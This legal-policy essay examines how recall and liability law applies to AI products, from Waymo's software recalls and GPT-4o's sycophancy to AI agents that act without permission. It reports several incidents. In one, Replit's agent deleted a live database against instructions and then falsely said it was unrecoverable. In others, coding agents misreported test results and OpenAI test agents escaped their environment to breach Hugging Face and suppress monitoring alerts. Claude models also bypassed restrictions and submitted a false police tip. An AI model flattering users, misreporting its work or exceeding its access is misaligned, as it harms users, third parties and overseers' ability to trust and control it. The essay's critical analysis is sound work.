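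The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicles and their equipment. It does not approve cars before sale, but a manufacturer must recall them if they have a safety-related defect, meaning one that poses an unreasonable risk of accidents, deaths or injuries. In its advice to motorists, the agency gives a broken radio, an air conditioner that doesn't cool and poor paintwork as examples of faults that don't qualify. Owners have to rely on the warranty for these.

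A federal appeals court held in 1975 that a significant number of failures in normal use can show a defect, and that the government does not have to identify the engineering cause. This helps regulators with AI products, because nobody may be able to trace a driving system's bad decision to a particular piece of its software.

A manufacturer that decides a safety-related defect exists must report it within five working days and then offer a free remedy. If the manufacturer refuses, NHTSA can investigate and order a recall, though manufacturers usually act before NHTSA issues an order.

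### How Waymo recalled its software

For example, a software fault in Waymo's driverless taxis became a safety defect without any reported injury. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo submitted to NHTSA, gives the chronology. On 11 and 19 April 2026, Waymo's cars drove past signs for closed ramps and into freeway construction zones in Phoenix six times. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had taken measures to prevent this. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way.

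Waymo restricted freeway driving again, and on 8 June its safety board decided on a recall. Waymo reported the recall four days later, and NHTSA filed it under self-driving software. Waymo described the defect as a risk of collisions because its cars could enter construction zones at speed. The cars either failed to recognise the zone or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards.

The recall covered 3,871 vehicles, and Waymo estimated that all of them had the defect. Every copy of a program has the same fault, whereas a loose terminal may affect only some of the kettles in a batch. Waymo left out cars that could not drive on freeways without a driver, because the fault did not pose that danger in them.

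The remedy was an update that made the software better at recognising construction zones and slowed the car when it might be in one. Waymo began installing it on 16 June and had updated every car by 29 June. No car had to go to a garage, and Waymo did not have to notify any owners because it owned all the cars.

A software update is quick, but it may not fix the defect. In November Waymo filed two more recalls, one of them again for driving in closed freeway lanes. The recalls followed a state ban on its freeway driving, according to Sinkewicz in *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways* (2026). They cover all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, according to Rivers in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026). The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* reports that Waymo was still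 developing a remedy for the closed-lane problem and knew of no related collisions or injuries.

NHTSA can also check whether a recall has worked. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because its cars could stop for a school bus and then drive on while the bus's lights were still flashing, as the company described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). On 6 November 2026 the agency opened an inquiry into the fix because most of the reported incidents had happened after Waymo installed it, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. In another Waymo recall, over flooded roads, NHTSA accepted temporary limits on where the cars drove but required the company to report a permanent remedy later.

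### Why a general chatbot has no such agency

None of these three agencies has clear authority over ChatGPT, even if it gives dangerous advice. ChatGPT is not a vehicle, it is probably not an "article", and OpenAI can avoid the FDA's rules as long as it does not offer ChatGPT for diagnosis or treatment. The same language model would come under NHTSA if a carmaker used it to steer, under the FDA if a company sold it as a treatment for depression, and probably under the CPSC if a toymaker put it in a teddy bear. American safety law has no category for a general chatbot that can do a little of what each of these specialised products does.

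The FTC can use its consumer protection powers against chatbot companies, but it has no general power to recall dangerous products. It can sometimes make a company delete software. In 2022 a settlement required WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, to destroy algorithms it had built with data from children who used its weight-loss app. The case was about collecting the data without parents' consent, not the quality of the dietary advice.

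States can fill some of the gap. California could keep Waymo off its freeways because driverless cars need a state permit, but a company needs no permit to launch a chatbot. A 2025 California law requires large AI developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office, generally within 15 days, but that office cannot order a company to withdraw a model. As of early December 2026, Congress was considering bills to create a federal AI regulator but had not passed any of them.

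### Britain

Britain divides the work by the kind of harm. The Office for Product Safety and Standards and local trading standards officers deal with dangerous consumer goods. In February 2026, a *Product Recall* notice covered a toy gun with water beads that could choke a child or cause internal injuries. The Competition and Markets Authority handles unfair commercial practices, which would include a misleading claim that a chatbot is safe for children. Since April 2025 it has been able to fine companies up to 10 per cent of their worldwide turnover without going to court first. It is less clear who could order a fix if the chatbot were dangerous but the company had made no claims about it, because Britain's general safety rules date from 2005 and were written with physical goods in mind. The EU regulation applies in Northern Ireland but not in the rest of the United Kingdom, as the law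 firm Baker McKenzie (2025) explains.

### The regulators compared

| Regulator | Trigger | Harm covered | Main powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU national authorities, under the General Product Safety Regulation | A dangerous consumer product (standalone software disputed) | Consumers' physical and mental health | Order a fix, withdrawal or recall; send a Safety Gate alert |
| EU national authorities, under the AI Act | An AI system that poses a risk and breaks the act | Health, safety and fundamental rights | Order correction, withdrawal or recall; impose fines |
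| EU AI Office and European Commission | A breach of the rules for general-purpose models, or a serious systemic risk | Large-scale harm, including loss of control and cyberattacks | Demand information, test models, require safeguards or withdrawal; fine up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| CPSC (US) | A substantial hazard in a household product | Mainly physical injury and illness | Order repair, replacement or refund after a hearing |
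| NHTSA (US) | A safety-related defect in a vehicle or its equipment | Road accidents, deaths and injuries | Investigate; order a recall with a free remedy |
| FDA (US) | A product intended for medical use | Patients' health | Refuse authorisation; order a recall |
| Office for Product Safety and Standards and trading standards (UK) | Dangerous consumer goods | Consumers' health and safety | Order withdrawal or recall |
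| Competition and Markets Authority (UK) | An unfair commercial practice | Mainly consumers' economic interests | Order a company to stop and compensate consumers; fine up to 10% of turnover |

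## Is sycophancy a safety defect or a quality defect?

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made the chatbot flatter its users. The company began withdrawing the update four days later. No regulator had ordered a recall, so OpenAI had to decide for itself how serious the fault was, and its published explanations show that it changed its mind.

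### The GPT-4o update

Developers train a chatbot partly by scoring its answers and adjusting the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explained that the update had added a score based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers and had changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the main score, which had kept sycophancy in check. A shorter account from earlier that week, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

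OpenAI's tests had not caught the problem. Its automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but nobody specifically flagged sycophancy. The company had discussed the risk for some time but had not built a pre-launch test for it. It gave the favourable numbers more weight than the testers' impressions and launched the new version.

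OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see that the model was misbehaving, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted roughly five days.

At the time, OpenAI could block a launch if a model failed its safety tests. These tests mostly concerned malicious users, though they also covered high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. The company used its tests for hallucination and deception mainly to track progress, and it assessed personality as part of a model's general usefulness. In effect, it treated sycophancy as the law treats a quality defect, as a reason to improve the product but not to keep it off the market. After the withdrawal, OpenAI acknowledged that such behaviour "can raise safety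 concerns", including about mental health and emotional over-reliance. It promised to let such problems block future launches, even if it could not measure them precisely.

A developer's classification does not bind a court, but the admission could matter as evidence. If a company releases a similar update in 2027 and someone is injured, the company can hardly claim under the Product Liability Directive (PLD) that nobody could have discovered the danger.

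### What researchers have measured

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, compared the answers of 11 language models with human advice. On about 3,000 general requests for personal advice, the models endorsed the user's actions 47 per cent more than people did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, using only posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong. In 51 per cent of these posts, the models judged that the writer had not behaved badly.

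In a third test, the models responded to more than 6,000 statements about harmful or irresponsible conduct, such as deceiving someone. Among replies that clearly took a side, 47 per cent endorsed the conduct. A typical model took a side in only about 1,400 replies, so it openly endorsed the conduct in roughly one reply in ten.

The study used a version of GPT-4o from November 2024, before the update that OpenAI withdrew. The model was therefore already sycophantic before that update, and withdrawing the update removed only an extreme case.

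Cheng and colleagues then tested the effect on users by having 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. On a seven-point scale, people whose chatbot took their side rated themselves about one point more in the right than the comparison group did, and they were half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. The researchers had told the comparison chatbot to treat the user's behaviour as unjustified, so the results do not show how much of the difference came from flattery and how much from criticism. Another experiment, with 804 people and hypothetical conflicts, found larger differences. The version in *Science*, by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), covers three experiments with 2,405 people in total.

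In a later trial that did include a neutral chatbot, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) followed 1,364 people for three weeks (*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*). Those with a sycophantic chatbot became nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask their friends and family. They rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for people with a neutral chatbot, but they did not spend less time with others. In a separate test with 1,099 people, users blamed the other person in a conflict no more after a single sycophantic conversation than after a neutral one. The measured effects on ordinary users are fairly small, at least over three weeks.

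Flattery does not necessarily lead to worse decisions either. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people a selection of 30 tasks, including dividing money between investments and forecasting the stock market. Participants first stated which way they were leaning, and some then consulted a chatbot. The chatbot was sycophantic, in that it was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if the argument supported the user's leaning. Yet on average the conversation moved people away from their initial leaning, probably because the chatbot also supplied useful information, since people's accuracy improved in tasks with a correct answer. A version instructed to flatter more moved people less, so flattery still had some influence, but even that version did not push people further towards their initial leaning than having no chatbot.

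The evidence on delusions concerns a much smaller and more vulnerable group. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, studied 391,562 messages from the conversations of 19 people who had reported psychological harm from chatbots, or whose families had. More than 80 per cent of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy. When users disclosed violent thoughts, the chatbots encouraged those thoughts in a third of cases. The researchers chose these conversations because of the reported harm, so the figures do not show how common such exchanges are or whether the chatbots caused the delusions.

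*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 589 excerpts from such conversations. Each model answered the user's messages in place of the original chatbot, and another language model scored the replies. In the original conversations, 86.2 per cent of replies contained delusional behaviour, such as endorsing the user's delusion. The rate was 50.3 per cent when GPT-4o answered the same messages again and 15.6 per cent for the newer GPT-5.4. Some of the drop comes from selection, because the researchers picked excerpts in which the original chatbot behaved badly.

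When the researchers added 350 earlier messages to a conversation, the models failed more often to discourage self-harm after a user expressed suicidal thoughts, with the failure rate rising from 30.0 to 41.1 per cent. Newer models can also be worse. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini models became more sycophantic between versions 2.0 and 2.5, and that version 3.0 only returned to the level of 2.0.

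The Raines and other families allege in American courts that sycophantic design contributed to suicides and delusions, and 42 attorneys general made similar accusations in their letter to AI companies. None of the research above establishes these claims. Mondaq describes sycophancy as a recurring theme in the lawsuits, but reports that courts have not adopted a general theory of when an AI system is defective.

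### Four results of the same flattery

Suppose a company sells a general chatbot for €20 a month, and the chatbot praises almost anything its users propose. The law would treat this behaviour differently depending on what happened next.

| Result | Product liability | Contract | Unfair commercial practices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praise for a poor essay | Absent | Strong for a feedback tool, weaker for a general chatbot | Strong if the company advertised honest feedback, otherwise weak |
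| A bad investment | Absent | Possible refund; weak for the lost money | Weak, unless the company was selling the investment |
| Distress without a diagnosis | Absent | Possible refund; national law decides on the distress | Moderate if flattery kept the user subscribed |
| Diagnosed illness or suicide | Strong on damage; defect and cause disputed | Secondary for the user, usually absent for relatives | Strong if the company made false safety claims |

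A student asks a chatbot for feedback on a weak scholarship essay, is told that it is outstanding and submits it unchanged. She has suffered no injury or other damage that the PLD covers, and flattery about an essay does not make the chatbot dangerous. Her claim is therefore under contract law. A chatbot sold as an essay coach is unfit for its purpose if it praises every essay. The claim is weaker against a general chatbot, because some users want encouragement and the company may have promised nothing about its feedback.

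If an update like OpenAI's made the chatbot a quarter less valuable for four days, the student's proportionate price reduction would be about 67 cents. She probably could not get even that, since the company is normally entitled to fix the fault first, and it did so within days. An authority could achieve more if the company had advertised "honest feedback", because it could stop the company from making that claim to any customer.

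**The investment.** A man tells a chatbot that he plans to put €20,000 into his cousin's food truck. The chatbot calls it a brilliant opportunity, he invests, and the business fails. Like Marta's €12,000, his loss is purely economic, so he would mainly have to rely on his contract. He would also have to show that the praise changed his decision. Conlon and Schwardmann's findings make that harder, because a court could not simply assume that a flattering chatbot leads people into worse investments. He would have a better case if he could show that he had been about to refuse his cousin.

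The law on unfair commercial practices would not help him much either, because the chatbot company does not sell food trucks. He would have a strong claim if a bank's chatbot flattered him into buying the bank's own fund.

A woman tells a chatbot every evening that her colleagues despise her, and it always agrees. She becomes anxious, sleeps badly and stops seeing them, but no doctor diagnoses an illness. Her distress falls below the threshold for psychological harm in the EU's Product Liability Directive (PLD). So do the largest measured effects on ordinary users, such as a slight drop in satisfaction with other people. A product safety authority could still consider her anxiety and poor sleep if the EU's general safety rules cover standalone software.

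An authority could argue that the constant agreement distorts her decision to keep paying. European law generally judges this by the average consumer, who is "reasonably well-informed and reasonably observant and circumspect", as *Consumer Rights and Algorithms* (2026) quotes the test. The company would say that such a person recognises flattery. But Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026) reports that participants in the experiments rated the sycophantic and critical chatbots as equally objective. This may be partly because the chatbots seldom told users outright that they were right and used neutral, academic language instead.

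A man with bipolar disorder tells a chatbot that he feels wonderful and no longer needs his medication. The chatbot congratulates him on trusting himself, he stops taking the tablets, and he is hospitalised with psychosis. His illness is damage under the PLD. He also has a good argument that the chatbot is defective, since the public can reasonably expect a chatbot not to applaud someone for stopping such treatment. He doesn't need to prove that the chatbot is sycophantic in general, because a single dangerous answer may be enough.

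Evidence that the product tends to be sycophantic would still help him, because the company might otherwise call the answer an isolated case. He could ask the court to order the company to disclose its tests. Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy* (2025) lists questions that would suit such a request, including what the company knew before launch, how it tested the effects on vulnerable people and whether it measured how flattery affected the time users spent on the product.

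The cause will be harder to prove, partly because he himself decided to stop taking his tablets. According to *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of research on patients' use of chatbots, "AI-associated psychosis" is not an established diagnosis, and the existing evidence cannot show that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis. He would need evidence about his own case, such as messages showing that, before the chatbot congratulated him, he intended to take his tablets. If he had died, his relatives would probably have no contract with the company, so they would have to rely on product liability or prove carelessness.

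Sycophancy is a quality defect in most everyday uses. It becomes a safety defect when the product foreseeably agrees with people about things that can injure them, such as stopping medication. The developer of a general chatbot cannot separate these uses before launch, because people use the same model for feedback on essays and for questions about medication. The developer therefore has good reason to treat sycophancy as a safety problem in its tests, even though most of the resulting legal claims would be about quality.

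### The argument in "Designed to Agree"

Stanford Law School's *Designed to Agree* argues that sycophancy is a defect in its own right and that tests can prove it. The essay discusses the Nippon Life case, in which ChatGPT allegedly agreed with a woman that her lawyer was gaslighting her and then helped her reopen a settled dispute.

It divides such conversations into four stages. In the first, the AI system explains the law as it relates to the user's facts, which is harmless. In the second, it applies the law to her case, which is where legal advice begins. In the third, it changes its assessment because of the conclusion she wants. In the fourth, it recommends action or drafts a legal document. Sycophancy occurs at the third stage and makes a user more likely to go from an explanation to a court filing. Agreeing with the user is not in itself sycophancy, since she may be right.

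The essay proposes a test for "preference sensitivity". A tester gives the system the same letter and neutral task twice, once with a hint that the user hopes the letter is wrong and once without. The tester then compares the conclusions, the system's confidence, the legal authorities it cites and the action it recommends. Next, the tester changes a fact that ought to matter, for example saying that the woman never signed the settlement, and checks whether the answer changes. The tester repeats this many times and over whole conversations. A system that disagrees by default is as defective as one that always agrees, and a refusal to answer also counts as a result.

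A developer can act on the results by holding back a model that fails or adding safeguards. The essay suggests that a chatbot about to produce a document for filing should slow down, ask for missing facts and present the counterarguments. If the user mentioned a deadline, a criminal charge or an existing lawyer, the chatbot would stop and refer her to a lawyer.

The test can show that a system gives way to its users' wishes, but to decide whether that is a safety defect or a quality defect, a court would still have to ask what happens to people as a result. In the Nippon case the harm is a legal bill, which would probably remain outside product liability however clearly the test revealed a fault. The same test would reveal a safety defect in a skin cancer app if the app called a mole suspicious in one run but harmless when the user added that she was terrified of hospitals.

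Stanford Law School's essay also considers a claim under American consumer protection law. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which a company that secretly steers a model towards goals consumers did not ask for may be deceiving them. The essay suggests that keeping users engaged could be such a goal, but acknowledges that this is an inference, because the statement does not mention engagement or sycophancy. A claimant would first have to prove that the developer trained the chatbot to keep users engaged.

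### If users like being flattered

A company might reply that its customers want agreement, and there is some evidence for this. In the same project as their three-week trial, Ibrahim and colleagues found that when 500 people tried a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot without knowing which was which, 54.6 per cent most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. On the company's view, a flattering chatbot is not defective, because it behaves as customers want.

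But users don't always prefer sycophancy. Conlon and Schwardmann found that people considered the more sycophantic version of their chatbot less useful and less enjoyable. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), many users described flattery as irritating rather than harmful, and one wanted ChatGPT to "just answer the damn question directly". People who chose the sycophantic chatbot in the three-way comparison mostly did so because they felt it understood them best or found it easiest to talk to, but users can enjoy a conversation and still misjudge the advice. Those who chose the challenging chatbot were more likely to mention objective advice.

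The objection is strongest in contract law, because a buyer may knowingly choose a lower standard of quality. A company could offer a "cheerleader" mode and have customers separately accept that its feedback will be one-sided. A student who chose that mode could not complain about the praise, but someone who bought an essay coach has not accepted one-sided feedback, even if she liked the praise at the time.

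Under the PLD, users' preferences don't excuse a danger, and a warning is not enough to make a product safe. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) supports that rule with an experiment in which 2,610 people discussed a real conflict with a sycophantic chatbot. Some saw a permanent banner warning that it might agree with them even when they were wrong. The banner slightly lowered their trust in the chatbot, but left them about as convinced that they were right and no more willing to make amends. A notice that the chatbot was AI had no detectable effect. The experiment concerned arguments between people, not medical decisions, but it gives courts a reason to doubt that a user who has read a warning can resist the flattery.

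### How much agreement is too much?

A company could also object that nobody can say where politeness ends and sycophancy begins. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) surveyed 106 experts for *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* and found that 94.3 per cent considered sycophancy a significant problem in current AI systems, but that the experts disagreed about which behaviours count. Most recognised unwarranted praise as sycophantic, but there was no such agreement about softened criticism or a comforting tone. Two established tests also gave opposite results for Google's Gemini because they measured different behaviours. Gemini ranked as the most sycophantic model in a test of whether models abandon correct facts under pressure, and as the least sycophantic in a test of how they respond to personal problems.

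The preference-sensitivity test avoids part of this problem because it compares the system with itself. The tester does not need to know how good an essay is to see that its grade rises when the student says she is proud of it. A chatbot that called every essay outstanding would pass that comparison, since the hint would make no difference. It would fail the second part of the test, in which the tester substitutes a much worse essay, because its praise would stay the same.

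The test doesn't settle how large a difference the law should tolerate. For contract claims, a court could look at comparable products, as it would for any other quality. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same 60 opening messages to 54 other models, which shows that such a comparison is practical. They found their chatbot about as sycophantic as the average, with no clear trend over time. After an update, the previous version is another possible standard, which OpenAI used when it restored the earlier GPT-4o.

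Market comparisons are less suitable for judging safety, because all the products on the market may be dangerous. But a court deciding a product liability claim can ask whether people are entitled to expect that a chatbot will not encourage a man to stop taking his medication, and it doesn't have to define sycophancy to do so. Experts who disagree about comforting tones would probably agree that people are entitled to expect this.

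### Users who were already vulnerable

The hardest objection is that flattery seriously harms only people who were already at risk. *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* (Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues, 2026) proposes that delusions develop when a user's vulnerability and habits combine with sycophancy and false information from the chatbot. If this is right, the company can say that its product is safe for nearly everyone and that something else caused the illness.

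Some evidence suggests that vulnerability is not the whole explanation. Cheng and colleagues found that flattery affected people's judgement across personalities and attitudes to AI. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026), even a perfectly rational simulated user became certain of something false if the chatbot was sycophantic enough. But neither study shows that a healthy person is likely to become psychotic, because the experiment measured opinions about everyday conflicts and the simulation had no human participants.

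The objection is rather weak as an argument about the defect. A company that offers a chatbot to everyone has to expect that some users are ill. With 500 million weekly users, a danger that affected one person in 100,000 would affect 5,000 people. A manufacturer of peanut biscuits cannot ignore allergies just because most customers have none. The company may also be able to recognise the risk as a conversation develops, since users in the transcripts often wrote openly about their delusions or suicidal thoughts.

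The objection is stronger on causation. Many legal systems hold a defendant responsible for the full injury even if the victim was unusually fragile, but the claimant must still show that the defect contributed to it. Shah and Morrin (2026), in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, describe a man in his thirties whose chatbot appeared to reinforce his delusions and contradicted medical advice during a drug-induced episode. If he sued, he would have to show that the chatbot had made his illness worse or delayed his treatment. If the court could separate that harm from the rest, the company would be liable only for that part.

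## Who answers when an AI system deceives users or acts without permission?

A flattering chatbot usually does harm through a decision its user makes, but an AI agent can delete files or enter someone else's computer without any further human decision, and then report that everything went well. Who has to pay depends mainly on who suffered the loss and what kind of loss it was. The victim may be a customer using the agent or a stranger who has never used it, and the harm may happen while the developer is only testing the agent.

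### When an agent misreports its work

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, an American investor in software companies, was building an app with an AI coding agent from Replit. He had told the agent to change nothing without his permission, but it deleted a live database with records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. The agent then falsely told him that the data could not be restored, and Lemkin restored it himself. The agent had also filled a database with invented people and misreported test results. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable, promised a refund and announced that the company would keep test databases separate from live ones.

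The false report can do more damage than the deletion. A customer who is wrongly told that his data is gone may spend weeks rebuilding it. If the agent reports a backup that it never made, he may not find out until he loses the original.

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study for the research organisation Transluce, examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. In about 2 per cent of them, the agent seriously misrepresented its success. At that rate, a firm whose programmers run 50 sessions a day would receive about one such misrepresentation daily. In one session, the agent deleted a test it had failed to convert to a new format, then reported the conversion as complete.

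Some AI models cheat far more than others. The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. Each model's score is the share of its runs that involved cheating, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports scores of 0.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one run, an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a large file another team was still using and didn't report it. Because Gray Swan designed the scenarios, the scores are better for comparing models than for estimating how often an agent cheats in everyday work.

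A consumer could use such a comparison to show that an agent is worse than is normal for its type. A business usually has to rely on its contract. Suppose a small architects' practice pays €1,200 a year for an agent that manages its files. The agent deletes the drawings for a current project but reports that it has backed them up, and the practice spends €40,000 on redrawing them. The practice has no claim under consumer law or the Product Liability Directive (PLD), which excludes claims by companies and the loss of data used for work. If the contract limits damages to a year's fees, the practice gets €1,200. German and British courts can strike down unreasonable limits in standard terms even between businesses, but the practice would have to go to court to learn whether this limit is one of them.

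One argument for leaving this to the contract is that the practice decided how much access to give the agent, and could have kept a separate copy of its drawings or bought insurance. But a false report undermines this argument, because the practice thought it had a copy. Customers can protect themselves only if they can find out what the agent has done, and checking every report by hand would remove much of the reason for buying an agent.

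American law may offer a way around the contract. In 2004 the Supreme Court of California allowed a helicopter manufacturer to sue a supplier for fraud over a purely financial loss. The supplier had issued false certificates stating that its clutches met the agreed specification. An agent's false message that "all tests passed" is much like one of those certificates. But fraud generally requires someone who knew the statement was false or did not care whether it was true, and nobody at the AI company will have read the message. The customer would have a better chance if she could show that the company knew its agent regularly produced false reports and sold it as reliable anyway.

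A false report can also be a safety defect. If a household agent falsely reports that it has switched off the hob, and the kitchen burns down, the householder has a claim under the PLD.

Most incidents are much less serious. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, a website by Reward Hacking in the Wild, has collected 3,607 public complaints about AI agents. A language model classed 17.2 per cent of them as involving destructive actions and 3.4 per cent as severe. The users' reports are unverified, and people are more likely to post about an agent that deleted their work than about one that worked as intended.

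### When an agent breaks into someone else's system

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing experimental models when a large group of agents got out of the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face had no contract with OpenAI governing the test and had not agreed to take any risk.

California sued on 16 November. According to the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* filed by the California Attorney General's Office, the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents, and OpenAI learned of it only when Hugging Face contacted it. The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, it says, OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI has admitted that it lost control of its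 agents more than 80 times during testing.

The suit rests on two California statutes. One prohibits unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, and the state argues, in part, that OpenAI gave false assurances about its safeguards. The other lets public authorities act against a public nuisance, which is an unreasonable interference with something the public shares, such as a river or a road. California argues that OpenAI's testing endangers everyone who relies on a computer connected to the internet.

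California wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, pay civil penalties and give up any profits from those practices, as Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. The penalties may matter least, because the maximum under the law on business practices is $2,500 per violation. If a court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation, OpenAI would owe at most $200,000. A court could count violations differently, for example by the number of people who saw a misleading assurance.

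OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit singles out one company over a challenge every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had since published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from its instructions or goals.

The nuisance claim is the more unusual one. American courts disagree about how far nuisance law extends beyond land and public spaces. A California appeal court used it in 2017 to make paint companies pay for dealing with lead paint in people's homes. But Oklahoma's highest court refused in 2021 to apply it to opioid marketing, partly because a manufacturer does not control its product after selling it. That objection does not apply to OpenAI's tests, since the company decides when to run them, with which models and under what restrictions. OpenAI's better argument is probably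 that its improved safeguards have removed the danger. The state will point to the other incidents to show that the danger remains.

The suit will not compensate Hugging Face, which is not a party to it, and neither will other states' inquiries. *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, an announcement from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, describes a group of 15 states that want information from OpenAI.

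Strict product liability would not help Hugging Face much either. It is a company, so it could not use the PLD, and in the United States it would face the economic loss rule. The main costs of a break-in are investigators, password replacement and lost working time, which courts are likely to class as purely economic. Another obstacle is that strict liability applies to businesses that sell or distribute a product, and OpenAI had not released the models it was testing.

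If the agent is already on the market, the victim can often sue the business that used it. Suppose a travel agency's AI agent breaks into a hotel's booking system to look for cheaper rooms. The hotel can argue that the travel agency was careless in giving the agent so much freedom. If the hotel wins, the travel agency will want to recover what it paid the hotel from the developer, but it faces the same contractual limits as the architects.

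### Is a test "putting into service"?

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, describes four types of behaviour that the company's Claude models showed in its own tests. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around restrictions to reach data behind a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to avoid the limits of its own browsing tool. Some of the websites belonged to American federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic said the cases had "minimal real-world impact".

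On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was generating and performing sample tasks on randomly chosen web pages. It submitted a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, indicating that it might have information about one of them, according to Anderson's *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic informed the police on 7 October, 81 days later, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. The police objected that such "cases involve real victims, grieving families", in the words of the headline of the Associated Press' *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026).

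Other tests affected companies more directly. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic disclosed three incidents in July, and in the most serious one, Claude Opus 4.7 got into a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data because the company had the same name as the test's fictional target.

The PLD did not apply to any of these incidents, which all happened before 9 December 2026. In later cases, a developer can avoid liability by proving that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. Article 4 defines putting into service as the first use in the EU, in the course of a commercial activity, of a product that nobody has yet placed on the market. A typical example is a lift that a manufacturer assembles in a customer's building.

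A claimant could argue that this covers testing, because a test is a use and an AI company tests a model in order to sell it. But in *Veedfald*, the case about the Danish hospital's perfusion fluid, the Court of Justice also said that the law does not cover uses contrary to the producer's intention, for example before manufacture is complete. An experimental model that escapes from a test fits that description fairly well. The words "in the EU" are another obstacle. If an American company tests a model on American servers and the model deletes a Parisian's photographs, the first use arguably occurs outside the EU, even though the harm occurs within it.

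The claimant's argument is stronger if the company already uses the model for its own work. AI companies have their models write software and do research for months before releasing them to customers, which looks like commercial use of a working product. Boone reports that some agents OpenAI used internally could suppress monitoring alerts, as the company disclosed in October. If such an agent, working in OpenAI's Dublin office, deleted an outsider's private files, a court could reasonably hold that the company had put it into service.

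In the case of the Philadelphia tip, Anthropic could not have claimed that the model had never reached the market, because Claude Haiku 4.5 had been on sale since October 2025. Anthropic is still not liable under the PLD, because the tip injured nobody and destroyed nothing, and so caused no damage that the PLD covers.

### Suing over a test without product liability

A victim can claim in negligence whether or not anyone has sold the model, but has to show that the developer owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and so caused a loss. Anthropic's explanations of its July incidents would be useful evidence. The Decoder reported that the company first classed them as infrastructure and operational errors, not alignment failures. A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blamed poor operational security and two faults in the models: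 motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. It added that it had described both faults in earlier system cards, the reports that accompany its models. Either explanation helps a claimant, because misconfiguring a network is an ordinary form of carelessness, and a developer that has already published a model's faults can expect them to recur.

Deciding whom to sue may be harder. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four break-ins, all during tests built by the same outside partner. The partner's environment was connected to the internet by mistake, while Anthropic had told the model that it was in a simulation. In another case, the tester was a government body, the UK AI Security Institute, which deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access. The model was running without its usual cyber safeguards,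 and in 9 of 43 runs it took unauthorised actions that affected real people or organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). A victim could sue both the developer and the tester, and each would presumably blame the other.

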